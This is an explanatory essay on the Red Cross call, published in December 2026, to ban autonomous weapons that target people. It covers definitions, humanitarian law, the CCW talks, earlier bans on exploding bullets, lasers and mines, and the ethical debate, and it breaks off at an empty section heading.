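# The Red Cross call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people

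## What the Red Cross is asking for, and the terms needed to follow it

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. On 3 December 2026, the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, which calls for an international ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC itself has asked governments since May 2021 to ban these weapons, to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and to limit all others. The article appeared less than two weeks after a conference in Geneva. In a statement on 20 November 2026, the ICRC complained that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

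The ICRC is asking for a narrower ban than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short paper the ICRC wrote for governments before the conference, states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Armed forces already rely on some of these weapons, mostly to shoot down missiles, and the ICRC's proposal would let them continue.

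### The organisation behind the demand

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is formally a private association under the Swiss Civil Code, but states gave it a mandate in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. These treaties protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians, and now bind every state. The ICRC also has a legal status equivalent to that of an international organisation, according to its *Our mandate and mission*. In a war between states, its delegates have a right to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians. They normally raise any violations they find with the responsible authorities in private, because their access to prisons and front lines depends on confidentiality.

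The ICRC argues in public about the making of new law. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement give it the task of preparing "any development" of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what a warring party may attack and by what means. The ICRC (2017) describes this work as consulting governments, drafting texts and submitting them to diplomatic conferences. The first drafts of the Geneva Conventions came about this way. Governments then rewrite such drafts and decide whether to adopt them, and the ICRC has no vote at that stage. Its reading of existing law is also not binding.

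Governments still listen to the ICRC. When it first called for the ban, the military news site Defense One (2021) reported that the organisation has "a unique standing among governments", and experts told the site that the call would reshape the international discussion. Part of that standing comes from restraint, since the ICRC seldom proposes new rules and has to keep the trust of the armies whose conduct it monitors. A defence ministry can dismiss a campaign group more easily than it can dismiss the body that drafted the conventions its soldiers train on. The ICRC's standing does not make it right about autonomous weapons, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires of them.

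### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the ICRC's definition, a person activates an autonomous weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight, sound or a radio signal. Software compares the measurements with a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that triggers a strike, for example the radar signature and speed of a certain type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon fires without any further human decision.

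The user therefore knows what kind of pattern will set the weapon off, but not which vehicle or person will match it, or exactly where and when. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, says in its *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A soldier lays a landmine and the weight of whoever steps on it sets it off, so the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the position paper that contains its legal case, lists several more sophisticated examples already in use. Active protection systems sit on armoured vehicles and destroy incoming rockets. Some loitering munitions circle over an area until they detect a radar or a tank, and then dive into it.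 AI concerns the ICRC because software that has learned from data what a target looks like can be so opaque that its users cannot predict or explain what will trigger it, and some of it keeps changing after activation. This is why the ICRC proposes a ban on unpredictable weapons, which would apply whether the target was a person or a truck.

Governments have come close to the same definition. In the Geneva talks they use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", which the *Rolling Text* (2025) of their expert group characterises as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of the target beforehand. According to a UN transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the group considers a weapon autonomous if soldiers give it only a class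 of targets and it selects which objects in that class to attack, whereas soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because the pilot watches the video and chooses what to hit. This remains true if the drone navigates automatically or uses software to stay locked on to a target the pilot has already chosen. But many systems have more than one mode, so the same drone can become an autonomous weapon if its operator switches on a function that lets it find and attack targets alone.

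The ban would also not cover software that recommends targets. Militaries use these decision-support systems to sift large amounts of data and propose what to strike, and a person then decides. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treats them as a separate danger, because people may rely too heavily on what the software proposes. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds may exercise little judgement, but the ban would still not apply, because a person has chosen the specific target.

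### People and objects as targets

The ICRC wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are those designed or used to target people directly. One example is a border sentry gun that fires whenever its cameras and heat sensors detect a human figure. Its target profile is a person. The ICRC would permit, within limits, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The Phalanx also finds and fires at its targets automatically, but its target profile is a fast object on course for the ship.

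Whether an autonomous weapon counts as anti-personnel depends on what triggers it, not on who it kills. A loitering munition designed to target tanks will probably kill the crew of any tank it hits, but it is still an anti-materiel weapon because its target profile describes a vehicle. Because the definition includes the word "used", a weapon built to hit vehicles becomes an anti-personnel autonomous weapon if a commander sets it to attack people, whatever its manufacturer intended.

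According to the position paper, most current military practice falls on the permitted side of this line. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The paper describes mines as an exception, because armies have used them with far fewer restraints. It also lists trends towards AI in targeting, swarms, more autonomy in weapons, and use against a wider range of targets and in more situations.

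### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Its rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than three quarters of states have joined. Many of these rules are also customary law, which binds states through general practice even without a treaty.

The basic rule, called distinction, requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Lawyers call tanks, military radars and warships military objectives by nature because they inherently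 contribute to military action. Other objects qualify only temporarily, such as a hotel where troops are sleeping or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers to the front becomes a civilian object again once they get off. Under Additional Protocol I, soldiers must presume in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is a civilian object.

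People's status also changes. Civilians lose their protection from attack only through direct participation in hostilities, and only while it lasts. Whether they are participating can depend on their purpose, which no sensor measures. In one of the position paper's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for personal gain keeps civilian protection, but one who steals to help the other side is participating directly in hostilities, and soldiers may attack that person during the theft.

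Soldiers gain protection when they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. A soldier can become hors de combat within seconds. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and states disagree about the white flag. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A related rule forbids the denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

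Two more rules concern civilians near a lawful target. Proportionality prohibits an attack if its planners should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must make this comparison before the attack and include foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of a damaged power supply. The rule of precautions requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose the weapons and methods that will spare civilians most, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. IHL also prohibits any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature because its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects.

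These duties fall on people. A soldier with a rifle can carry them out when firing at a particular person, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to do so earlier. In the ICRC's reading, the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike that might follow will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the weapon's area and for as long as it stays active. This reading assumes that an "attack" begins at activation rather than when a target sets off the weapon, which lawyers dispute. If the ICRC is right, the task is manageable for a gun that guards a ship on the open sea for an hour, but much harder for a munition that roams over a city for a day. The ICRC therefore proposes limits on time, area and type of target for the weapons it would not ban.

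### The treaty behind the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains little more than procedure. The bans and restrictions stand in separate protocols, which each state may join or leave aside. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a register kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gave these figures in March 2025, when the convention had 128 parties:

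| Protocol | What it covers | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| I (1980) | Bans weapons that injure by fragments invisible to X-rays | 121 |
| II (as amended in 1996) | Bans undetectable anti-personnel mines; restricts other mines and booby traps | 107 |
| III (1980) | Bans incendiary attacks on civilians and restricts other uses of fire weapons | 117 |
| IV (1995) | Bans lasers designed to blind people permanently | 111 |
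| V (2003) | Requires parties to clear unexploded munitions and protect civilians from them | 99 |

Any party to the convention may propose a new protocol at any time, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains in its guide. The ICRC would accept its proposed rules either as a new protocol or as another binding treaty.

The difficulty is that the CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021) reports that a few countries prevented progress on both incendiary and autonomous weapons at the convention's Sixth Review Conference, one of the meetings that the parties hold every five years. Critics say consensus gives the best-armed states a veto. But it also has an advantage, since the United States, Russia and China all belong to the CCW, and a rule they accepted would cover far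 more of the world's weapons than one adopted without their agreement.

Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them. The group cannot adopt a treaty, but it has spent its latest sessions working on possible elements of one. Its chair drafted these in a document that participants called the "rolling text" because it changed from meeting to meeting. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report, with the finished "set of elements", by consensus on 4 September 2026. To turn the elements into law, the parties would have to agree first on a mandate to negotiate and then on a protocol, and each state would have to decide whether to join.

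Most of the discussion has followed what diplomats call the two-tier approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the others. The approach rests on the idea that people must keep real control over the use of force, but there is no agreed wording for this. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, insists on "meaningful human control" in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). Several governments preferred "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in a working paper for the CCW (2025), and saw growing agreement on that phrase. The governments' wording leaves more room to argue that a given situation calls for less control.

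The two-tier approach does not specify which weapons belong in the upper tier, where they would be banned. The ICRC puts weapons that target people there, along with unpredictable ones. A government can endorse the approach and still want to ban only weapons that no army could ever use lawfully, which would add little to existing IHL. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC backed the group's draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations, but objected that it contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

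## 1868 to 1997: earlier bans on weapons used against people, and how they have held

The rules on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and landmines all ended up banning a weapon for use against people while allowing a similar one for use against objects. The ICRC wants the same distinction for autonomous weapons. Of the three bans, only the one on mines took away a weapon that soldiers were using all over the world. The mine ban is also the closest precedent for the ICRC's proposal, and five states have left it since 2025.

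### Exploding bullets, 1868

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it struck something hard. Its main purpose was to blow up ammunition wagons. Four years later the Russians had a version that exploded on contact with something soft, such as a human body. According to the ICRC's introduction to the *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country take advantage of it, so it proposed an international ban. The ICRC, then five years old, did not initiate the proposal.

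The result was the first formal agreement against the use of a particular weapon in war. In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* of December 1868, governments gave up any projectile under 400 grams that explodes or carries an incendiary charge. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, exceed that aim. An ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight, and an explosive one mostly adds to the wound. This reasoning is based on the suffering of combatants and does not depend on any danger to civilians.

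The promise applied only in wars between parties to the agreement, and it lapsed as soon as any other state joined either side.

Nineteen states, most of those then in existence, had joined by the end of 1869, according to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law. The limit of 400 grams was the weight of the smallest artillery shell of the time, so the ban did not affect artillery. Armies broke the limit in the First World War by introducing exploding bullets against aircraft. They later introduced grenades lighter than 400 grams and exploding bullets against equipment, and nobody objected to any of these weapons. In the study's reading, a customary rule survives against "the anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body".

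A ban on a type of ammunition thus became a ban on one way of using it. This somewhat helps the ICRC's case, because the part that protects people lasted. But it also shows that states will quietly reinterpret a ban once the technology becomes useful to them.

### Blinding lasers, 1995

The ICRC did much more to bring about the ban on blinding lasers, as its lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare laser attacks on people illegal, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. The participants disagreed about whether existing law forbade soldiers to blind their enemies, but the great majority wanted a specific rule.

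The ICRC had trouble explaining why blinding lasers should be banned. A laser hits what the soldier aims at, so it is not indiscriminate, and it does not kill. Opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers considered deliberate blinding lawful, even if it was permanent. Doswald-Beck found that officials readily accepted limits to protect civilians, but many resisted limits on the injuries they could inflict on enemy soldiers. The ICRC responded with medical evidence about sudden blindness and the severe depression that follows it. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people meets the same resistance, because it would also protect combatants.

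By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol to the CCW, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Then Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind a person a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. The Pentagon dropped its opposition on 1 September, three weeks before the negotiations opened in Vienna. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

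The ban covers laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". France understood "specifically designed" to mean designed for nothing else, while the United States said that the phrase also covered a weapon with several functions. The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American reading into the text, and they did so by adding the words quoted above. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons and disable optical equipment, provided they take feasible precautions against blinding anyone. The protocol also forbids states to transfer blinding lasers to anyone else, but it does not forbid making them, because four states objected that a ban on production would require verification.

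When the protocol on blinding lasers came into force in July 1998, an ICRC press release called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield (reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). That is nearly right, although the United States had sent two kinds of laser to the 1991 Gulf War without using them. However, *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC itself had named an American soldier in that war as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser.

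No army had to give up a weapon it relied on, so armies may have held back since then partly from lack of interest. But two countries had blinding lasers almost ready. The United States cancelled its rifle-mounted system while the conference was still under way, and Doswald-Beck reported signs that China's Norinco had withdrawn its own, so the negotiations seem to have stopped at least one weapon.

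### Anti-personnel mines, 1997

The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, required far more of states. The ICRC's guide to the treaty, *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), describes it as the first in which states completely banned a weapon already in widespread use. Armies had laid mines for over a century, and more than 70 countries had mines in the ground at the time the guide was published.

Both of the classic objections applied to mines. A mine cannot distinguish a patrol from a child playing football, and it may still kill people fifty years after the war. It also causes terrible wounds. A blast mine tears off one or both legs and drives soil, metal and bone into what remains. From 1990 the ICRC and other organisations documented the civilian casualties, many in places where the fighting had stopped.

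The ICRC also addressed the argument that armies could use mines responsibly. It had military experts examine 26 conflicts going back to the Second World War. They found that soldiers had rarely laid mines as the law and their own doctrine required, and that doing so in combat was extremely difficult even for well-trained professional armies. This weakened the case for stricter rules on use, since armies were not following the existing ones.

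The parties to the CCW nevertheless tried stricter rules on mines first. France asked for a review of the convention's mines protocol in 1993, and the parties took it up at the same Vienna conference that produced the laser ban, but the talks on mines broke down. Two more sessions in Geneva in 1996 led to an amended protocol, which the ICRC and many governments considered weak and too complicated to apply. Because decisions required consensus, states that wanted to keep their mines could block anything stronger.

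Canada then took the matter out of the CCW. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 governments in Ottawa by inviting all states to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Austrian diplomats had brought a draft treaty, according to a legal history by the United Nations (2010), and they circulated it worldwide in November. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with 10 abstentions, to call for a ban. At a conference in Brussels the following June, 97 governments signed a declaration committing them to negotiate a ban based on the Austrian draft. Negotiators from 91 countries finished the text in Oslo in less than three weeks, and more than 120 countries signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition that had led the public pressure, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its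 coordinator, Jody Williams.

The Ottawa process was quick because the governments that ran it had agreed on the aim beforehand and opponents could not hold up the text. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and the treaty still does not bind them. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would face the same trade-off between agreeing on a text quickly and binding the countries that oppose it.

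### How the mine ban has held

The Ottawa Treaty's ban on anti-personnel mines held well for more than two decades. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual Landmine Monitor, 94 countries have destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. Even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using anti-personnel mines for years.

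Russia laid mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022, and five of its neighbours have since left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, Finland followed early in 2026, and Poland left on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The withdrawals were lawful because the treaty lets a state leave if it is not at war. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 parties before the exits took effect. Lebanon has since joined, so there are now 162.

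Ukraine announced its withdrawal from the mine ban treaty on 29 June 2025, the Cyprus Mail's *Landmine casualties hit four year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) reported, although a withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. Military analysts said that mines could help slow the Russian advance. On 21 July, Ukraine said it would suspend its obligations until the end of the war. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage". Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and several states have sent objections to the UN. Their legal case is strong, because the parties undertook "never under any circumstances" to use these mines and a weapons ban that lapsed in wartime would be of little use.

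The St Petersburg Declaration would have released Ukraine at once, because it imposed no duties towards an enemy outside the agreement. Such a clause would suit a mine ban badly, because the mines a country lays on its own soil mostly endanger its own people, whether or not the enemy has signed. Still, a commander who is short of infantry is at a real disadvantage if the ban binds only his side.

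The latest casualty figures are bad, but little can be learned from them about the European withdrawals. Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84 percent of them were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both the army, which the treaty does not bind, and the militias fighting it lay mines. Syria had 1,602, as people went home after the fall of the Assad government to land still full of explosives. Landmine Monitor also found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines.

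Supporters of a ban can fairly say that the mine treaty emptied arsenals, cleared land and influenced even governments that rejected it, and that 162 states still accept it. Sceptics can reply that the five states that withdrew did so when they came to believe they might need mines against Russia, which had never given them up. Russia would be just as free to stay outside a new treaty. The sceptics' argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for lasers, because armies expect autonomy to be useful. It is also a reason to act early, because an army has less to lose by renouncing a weapon before it has built its defences around it.

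### How far an autonomous weapon resembles a mine

Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* reproduces the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine as one that is designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will disable, wound or kill at least one person. The definition therefore depends on the victim's part in setting off the mine. The CCW's amended protocol had said "primarily designed", which might have let states keep a mine that reacted to both vehicles and people, and the Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily".

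Set beside the ICRC's definition of an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, the elements compare as follows:

| Element | Anti-personnel mine | Anti-personnel autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface | Any weapon, fixed or mobile |
| Trigger | A person who touches it or comes near | A person whose heat, shape, movement or signal matches the target profile |
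| What the user knows | Where the mine lies, but not who will set it off, or when | The target profile and the area, but not who will match the profile, or exactly where and when |
| Effect | Incapacitates, injures or kills people | The same |
| Legal test | What the designers intended | What the designers intended or how the user employs it |
| Permitted if a soldier triggers it | A munition fired by remote control | A remotely piloted drone |
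| Permitted if it targets objects | An anti-vehicle mine | An autonomous weapon against missiles or vehicles, within limits |

Anti-personnel mines and autonomous weapons are closely alike in their trigger and effect. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, an early appeal from the campaign group Article 36, Bolton, Nash and Moyes point out that both weapons respond to an incoming signal with force, whether the signal is the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infra-red sensor.

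The Ottawa ban left out anti-vehicle mines for practical reasons. They normally need 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure, compared with 0.5 to 50 for an anti-personnel mine, so a person on foot will not usually set one off. Armies also lay fewer of them, and they are easier to find. They still kill civilians who drive over them. Bolton and colleagues would ban these mines too, along with most autonomous weapons, because they object to any machine that decides to kill. This creates a difficulty for the ICRC, because if the wrong lies in the automatic response to a signal, a tank's crew is wronged as much as a soldier on foot. The ICRC therefore needs another reason to limit its proposed ban to weapons that target people. Its legal argument provides one, which is that a tank, unlike a person, is a military objective by nature.

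Mines also killed people long after wars had ended, which caused much of the revulsion against them. Autonomous weapons may not do this, since a drone comes down when its battery is empty. But the negotiators did not consider a time limit enough, since they also banned "smart" mines that destroy or disarm themselves after a set period. A mine senses little more than weight or touch. An autonomous weapon with a camera and software can take in much more, though lawyers dispute whether it could ever use that information to tell a fighter from a civilian.

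The analogy with earlier bans is weakest in what would be banned. Mines are physical objects that soldiers can count and blow up. Wallach, a supporter of a ban who testified at the CCW in April 2016, writes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that lethal autonomy is "a feature set" that engineers can add to many, if not all, weapons. A few lines of code may be all that separates a lethal robot from a harmless one. He adds that mines and blinding lasers were fairly easy to define, and that investigators could prove their use afterwards. A drone strike, by contrast, may leave the same wreckage whether a pilot or a program picked the victim.

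Yet the older bans already deal with functions to some extent. Soldiers may fire certain fragmentation munitions by remote control, but according to the ICRC's FAQ on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, the same munition is banned if the victim sets it off, for instance by stepping on it. The laser protocol likewise applies to a weapon even if blinding is just one of its functions. Lawyers can therefore define a forbidden function, but a software setting is harder to see than a tripwire, and a state that gave up autonomous attacks on people would usually keep its drones. Such a ban would also be easier to abandon, because a country that left it could install the targeting software on drones it already owned, while a country that leaves the mine treaty has to make or buy new mines.

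## 2012 to 2020: the moral case against machines that target people, and the replies

The ICRC's case against landmines and blinding lasers relied on medical evidence. Critics of autonomous weapons had no comparable record of victims when Human Rights Watch published its case against "killer robots" in 2012, so they argued mainly from principle. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), earlier debates about weapons focused on their effects, while this one is also about how the decision to kill is made.

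Christof Heyns was a South African law professor who, as the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked governments in 2013 to suspend the development and use of these weapons. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he separates two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether autonomous weapons can hit lawful targets and spare everyone else at least as well as soldiers do. Lawyers and engineers dispute the answer, and Heyns expects it to favour the machines more often as technology improves. The second, "Should they do it?", is whether machines should have power over life and death even if they choose targets better than people do.

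Philosophers call an objection consequentialist if it depends on results, and deontological if it would hold even if the results were good. The difference matters for a treaty because a ban based only on the machines' mistakes would lose its justification once they made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

### Killing needs someone who weighs the reasons

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war already presupposes a human decision to kill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

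1. Killing in war is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. It is arbitrary unless someone considers the reasons for taking those particular lives before the attack.
3. A machine cannot consider reasons. It applies rules that people wrote beforehand.
4. Commanders may delegate the decision only to someone who can carry out the duty that comes with it.
5. Therefore no machine may begin a lethal attack on its own, however accurate it is.

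Asaro compares the decision to kill with a trial, in which a person has to judge whether a general rule fits the case. Heyns makes the same comparison and argues that people would not accept justice from a computer even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's.

The second premise is the most open to dispute, because the law of war supports it only in part. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants simply because of their status, and Heyns accepts that commanders need not identify individuals who pose an immediate threat. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider the people in it one by one. Heyns therefore asks for less than Asaro does. He requires someone to deliberate at some point in the process leading to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot.

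The roboticist Ronald Arkin had already made the opposite case in a 2009 book, which *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarises. He argued that soldiers commit war crimes alarmingly often, and that a machine should only have to behave better than the average soldier, not be morally perfect. Machines feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Heyns gives the example of a soldier who meets a stranger who may or may not be a fighter, and shoots at once because he fears for his life. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Such restraint might save many civilians over a whole war.

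If Arkin is right, requiring a human decision will lead to more deaths. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, replies to the moral case in detail in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He quotes three philosophers who have moral objections to these weapons but concede that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh a machine's inability to act for the right reasons.

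Asaro replies to Arkin that armies can have the benefit without handing the decision to a machine. A remotely controlled robot already keeps its operator out of danger, which removes much of the fear. Software that recognised civilians better than people do could advise the operator instead of firing by itself. This is a good answer when the operator has a working radio link and time to decide. It fails against incoming missiles, where the ICRC accepts that people may react too slowly, but shooting down missiles doesn't require a weapon that targets people.

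Heyns rejects machines that target people on their own, even if they would save lives. He argues that human rights law forbids torture even where it might prevent a bombing, so it does not always require the option with the fewest deaths. Heller grants that nobody can refute a position like this, since people either accept its premises or do not.

Heyns also questions whether the machines would save as many lives as their supporters expect, because a soldier may spare someone he could lawfully kill, while a machine set to use all the force the law permits would not. Heller replies that the anger and stress of combat do far more harm than compassion does good. Neither has figures that settle the matter. The ICRC observed in 2018 that claims that such weapons would lower the risk to civilians were still disputed for lack of evidence.

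### The dignity of the person who is killed

Heyns relies on dignity to explain what is wrong with a killing that nobody has deliberated about:

1. People whom soldiers may lawfully kill still have a right to dignity.
2. Dignity requires others to treat each person as an irreplaceable individual, not as an object.
3. An autonomous weapon strikes whoever matches its target profile, without any understanding of what a life is worth.
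4. It therefore treats its victims as objects, and violates their dignity even when it kills a lawful target.

Heyns supports this with examples from outside war. Human rights lawyers widely condemn the mandatory death penalty because the legislature decides in advance and in general terms who must die. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because shooting it down would violate the dignity of the people on board. Heyns argues that whoever programs an autonomous weapon also decides about hypothetical people, without knowing the circumstances in which they will die.

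The comparison is imperfect. A court has the accused in front of it, and the airline passengers had done nothing to lose their protection, whereas an enemy soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to a category.

Heyns also argues that someone under attack can hope the enemy will relent. He admits that modern war seldom gives people a real chance to plead for their lives, but he believes that autonomous weapons would remove even the possibility, and that everyone living with this prospect would be worse off.

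The usual objection to the dignity argument is that shells and bombs respect dignity no more than autonomous weapons do. Heller points out that the crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals under its bombs, and neither do gunners who use radar to aim at an enemy battery. He says most drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identities nobody knew. The victim of a missile cannot tell whether a human or a computer released it, and might prefer an accurate machine to a bayonet or a flamethrower.

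If killing people without seeing them as individuals violates their dignity, then much of modern warfare violates it too. A critic of autonomous weapons could accept that conclusion, but the dignity argument would then apply to much of modern warfare and not specifically to autonomous weapons.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer with the example of soldiers who fire at a suspected enemy position to make the enemy reveal itself. The soldiers may not know who is there, but they understand what it means to kill someone and, unlike any machine, can take responsibility for it.

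This makes the argument depend on whether a person who understands killing chose the attack, and much less on how the attacker saw the victim. The commander who activates an autonomous weapon is also such a person, so the dispute is about whether the commander's choice is close enough to the death that follows.

### The moral agency of the user

The ICRC discussed that connection with independent experts in August 2017 and published its conclusions in April 2018. It argues that machines cannot bear moral responsibility, so people must, and that to bear it, the user of a weapon has to intend the particular attack and be able to justify it. A soldier who fires at a specific vehicle on a specific street corner can do this, but the user of an autonomous weapon, who knows only the target profile, the area and the period, does not intend the specific attack. The ICRC concludes that the victim's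 match with the profile may be a cause of the death but is not a moral reason for it.

The ICRC compares this to laying a landmine. It also describes a psychological danger called the "moral buffer", in which operators come to feel that responsibility has passed to the machine.

In 2018 the ICRC had not yet called for a ban, but it described concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity as together "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It said these concerns might also limit the use of autonomous weapons against objects, depending on the danger to people.

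The ICRC also looked at public opinion. The Martens Clause, a provision of international humanitarian law dating from 1899, protects people in cases that no treaty covers under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 percent supported them. Opposition was highest in Russia, at 69 percent, and lowest in India, at 31 percent. The ICRC warns that opinion is not the same as conscience, and that people may understand the questions differently. The results it cites also concern autonomous weapons in general, so they only weakly support a ban on those that target people.

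Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, also starts from the premise that machines have no moral agency, but she argues against a ban in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018). She argues that machines therefore cannot make the judgements that IHL requires, and that the law already rules out any weapon that would have to make them. She thinks well-designed automation under human control can help soldiers obey the law, but she describes a machine gun triggered by a heat sensor as a misuse of simple automation. She may therefore object less to the aim of banning such a gun than to the claim that banning it requires a new treaty.

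Heller argues that whenever an autonomous weapon kills, a human has decided to kill, because the weapon executes rules that humans programmed. He adds that weapons and tactics that armies have used for decades without ethical objection would fail the ICRC's test. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War waited in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognised. In barrage fire, soldiers fill an area with shells or bullets without aiming at anyone in particular.

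Schwarz and Renic answer that the torpedo and the mine are poor comparisons, because the weapons that worry critics will use AI to identify a much broader range of targets with far more autonomy. Another difference supports the ICRC's later, narrower proposal. The torpedo and the CAPTOR attack submarines. Barrage fire kills people directly, but soldiers choose the place and the moment. The anti-personnel mine is the established weapon that strikes people at a moment nobody chose, and most states have banned it.

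### The idealised soldier

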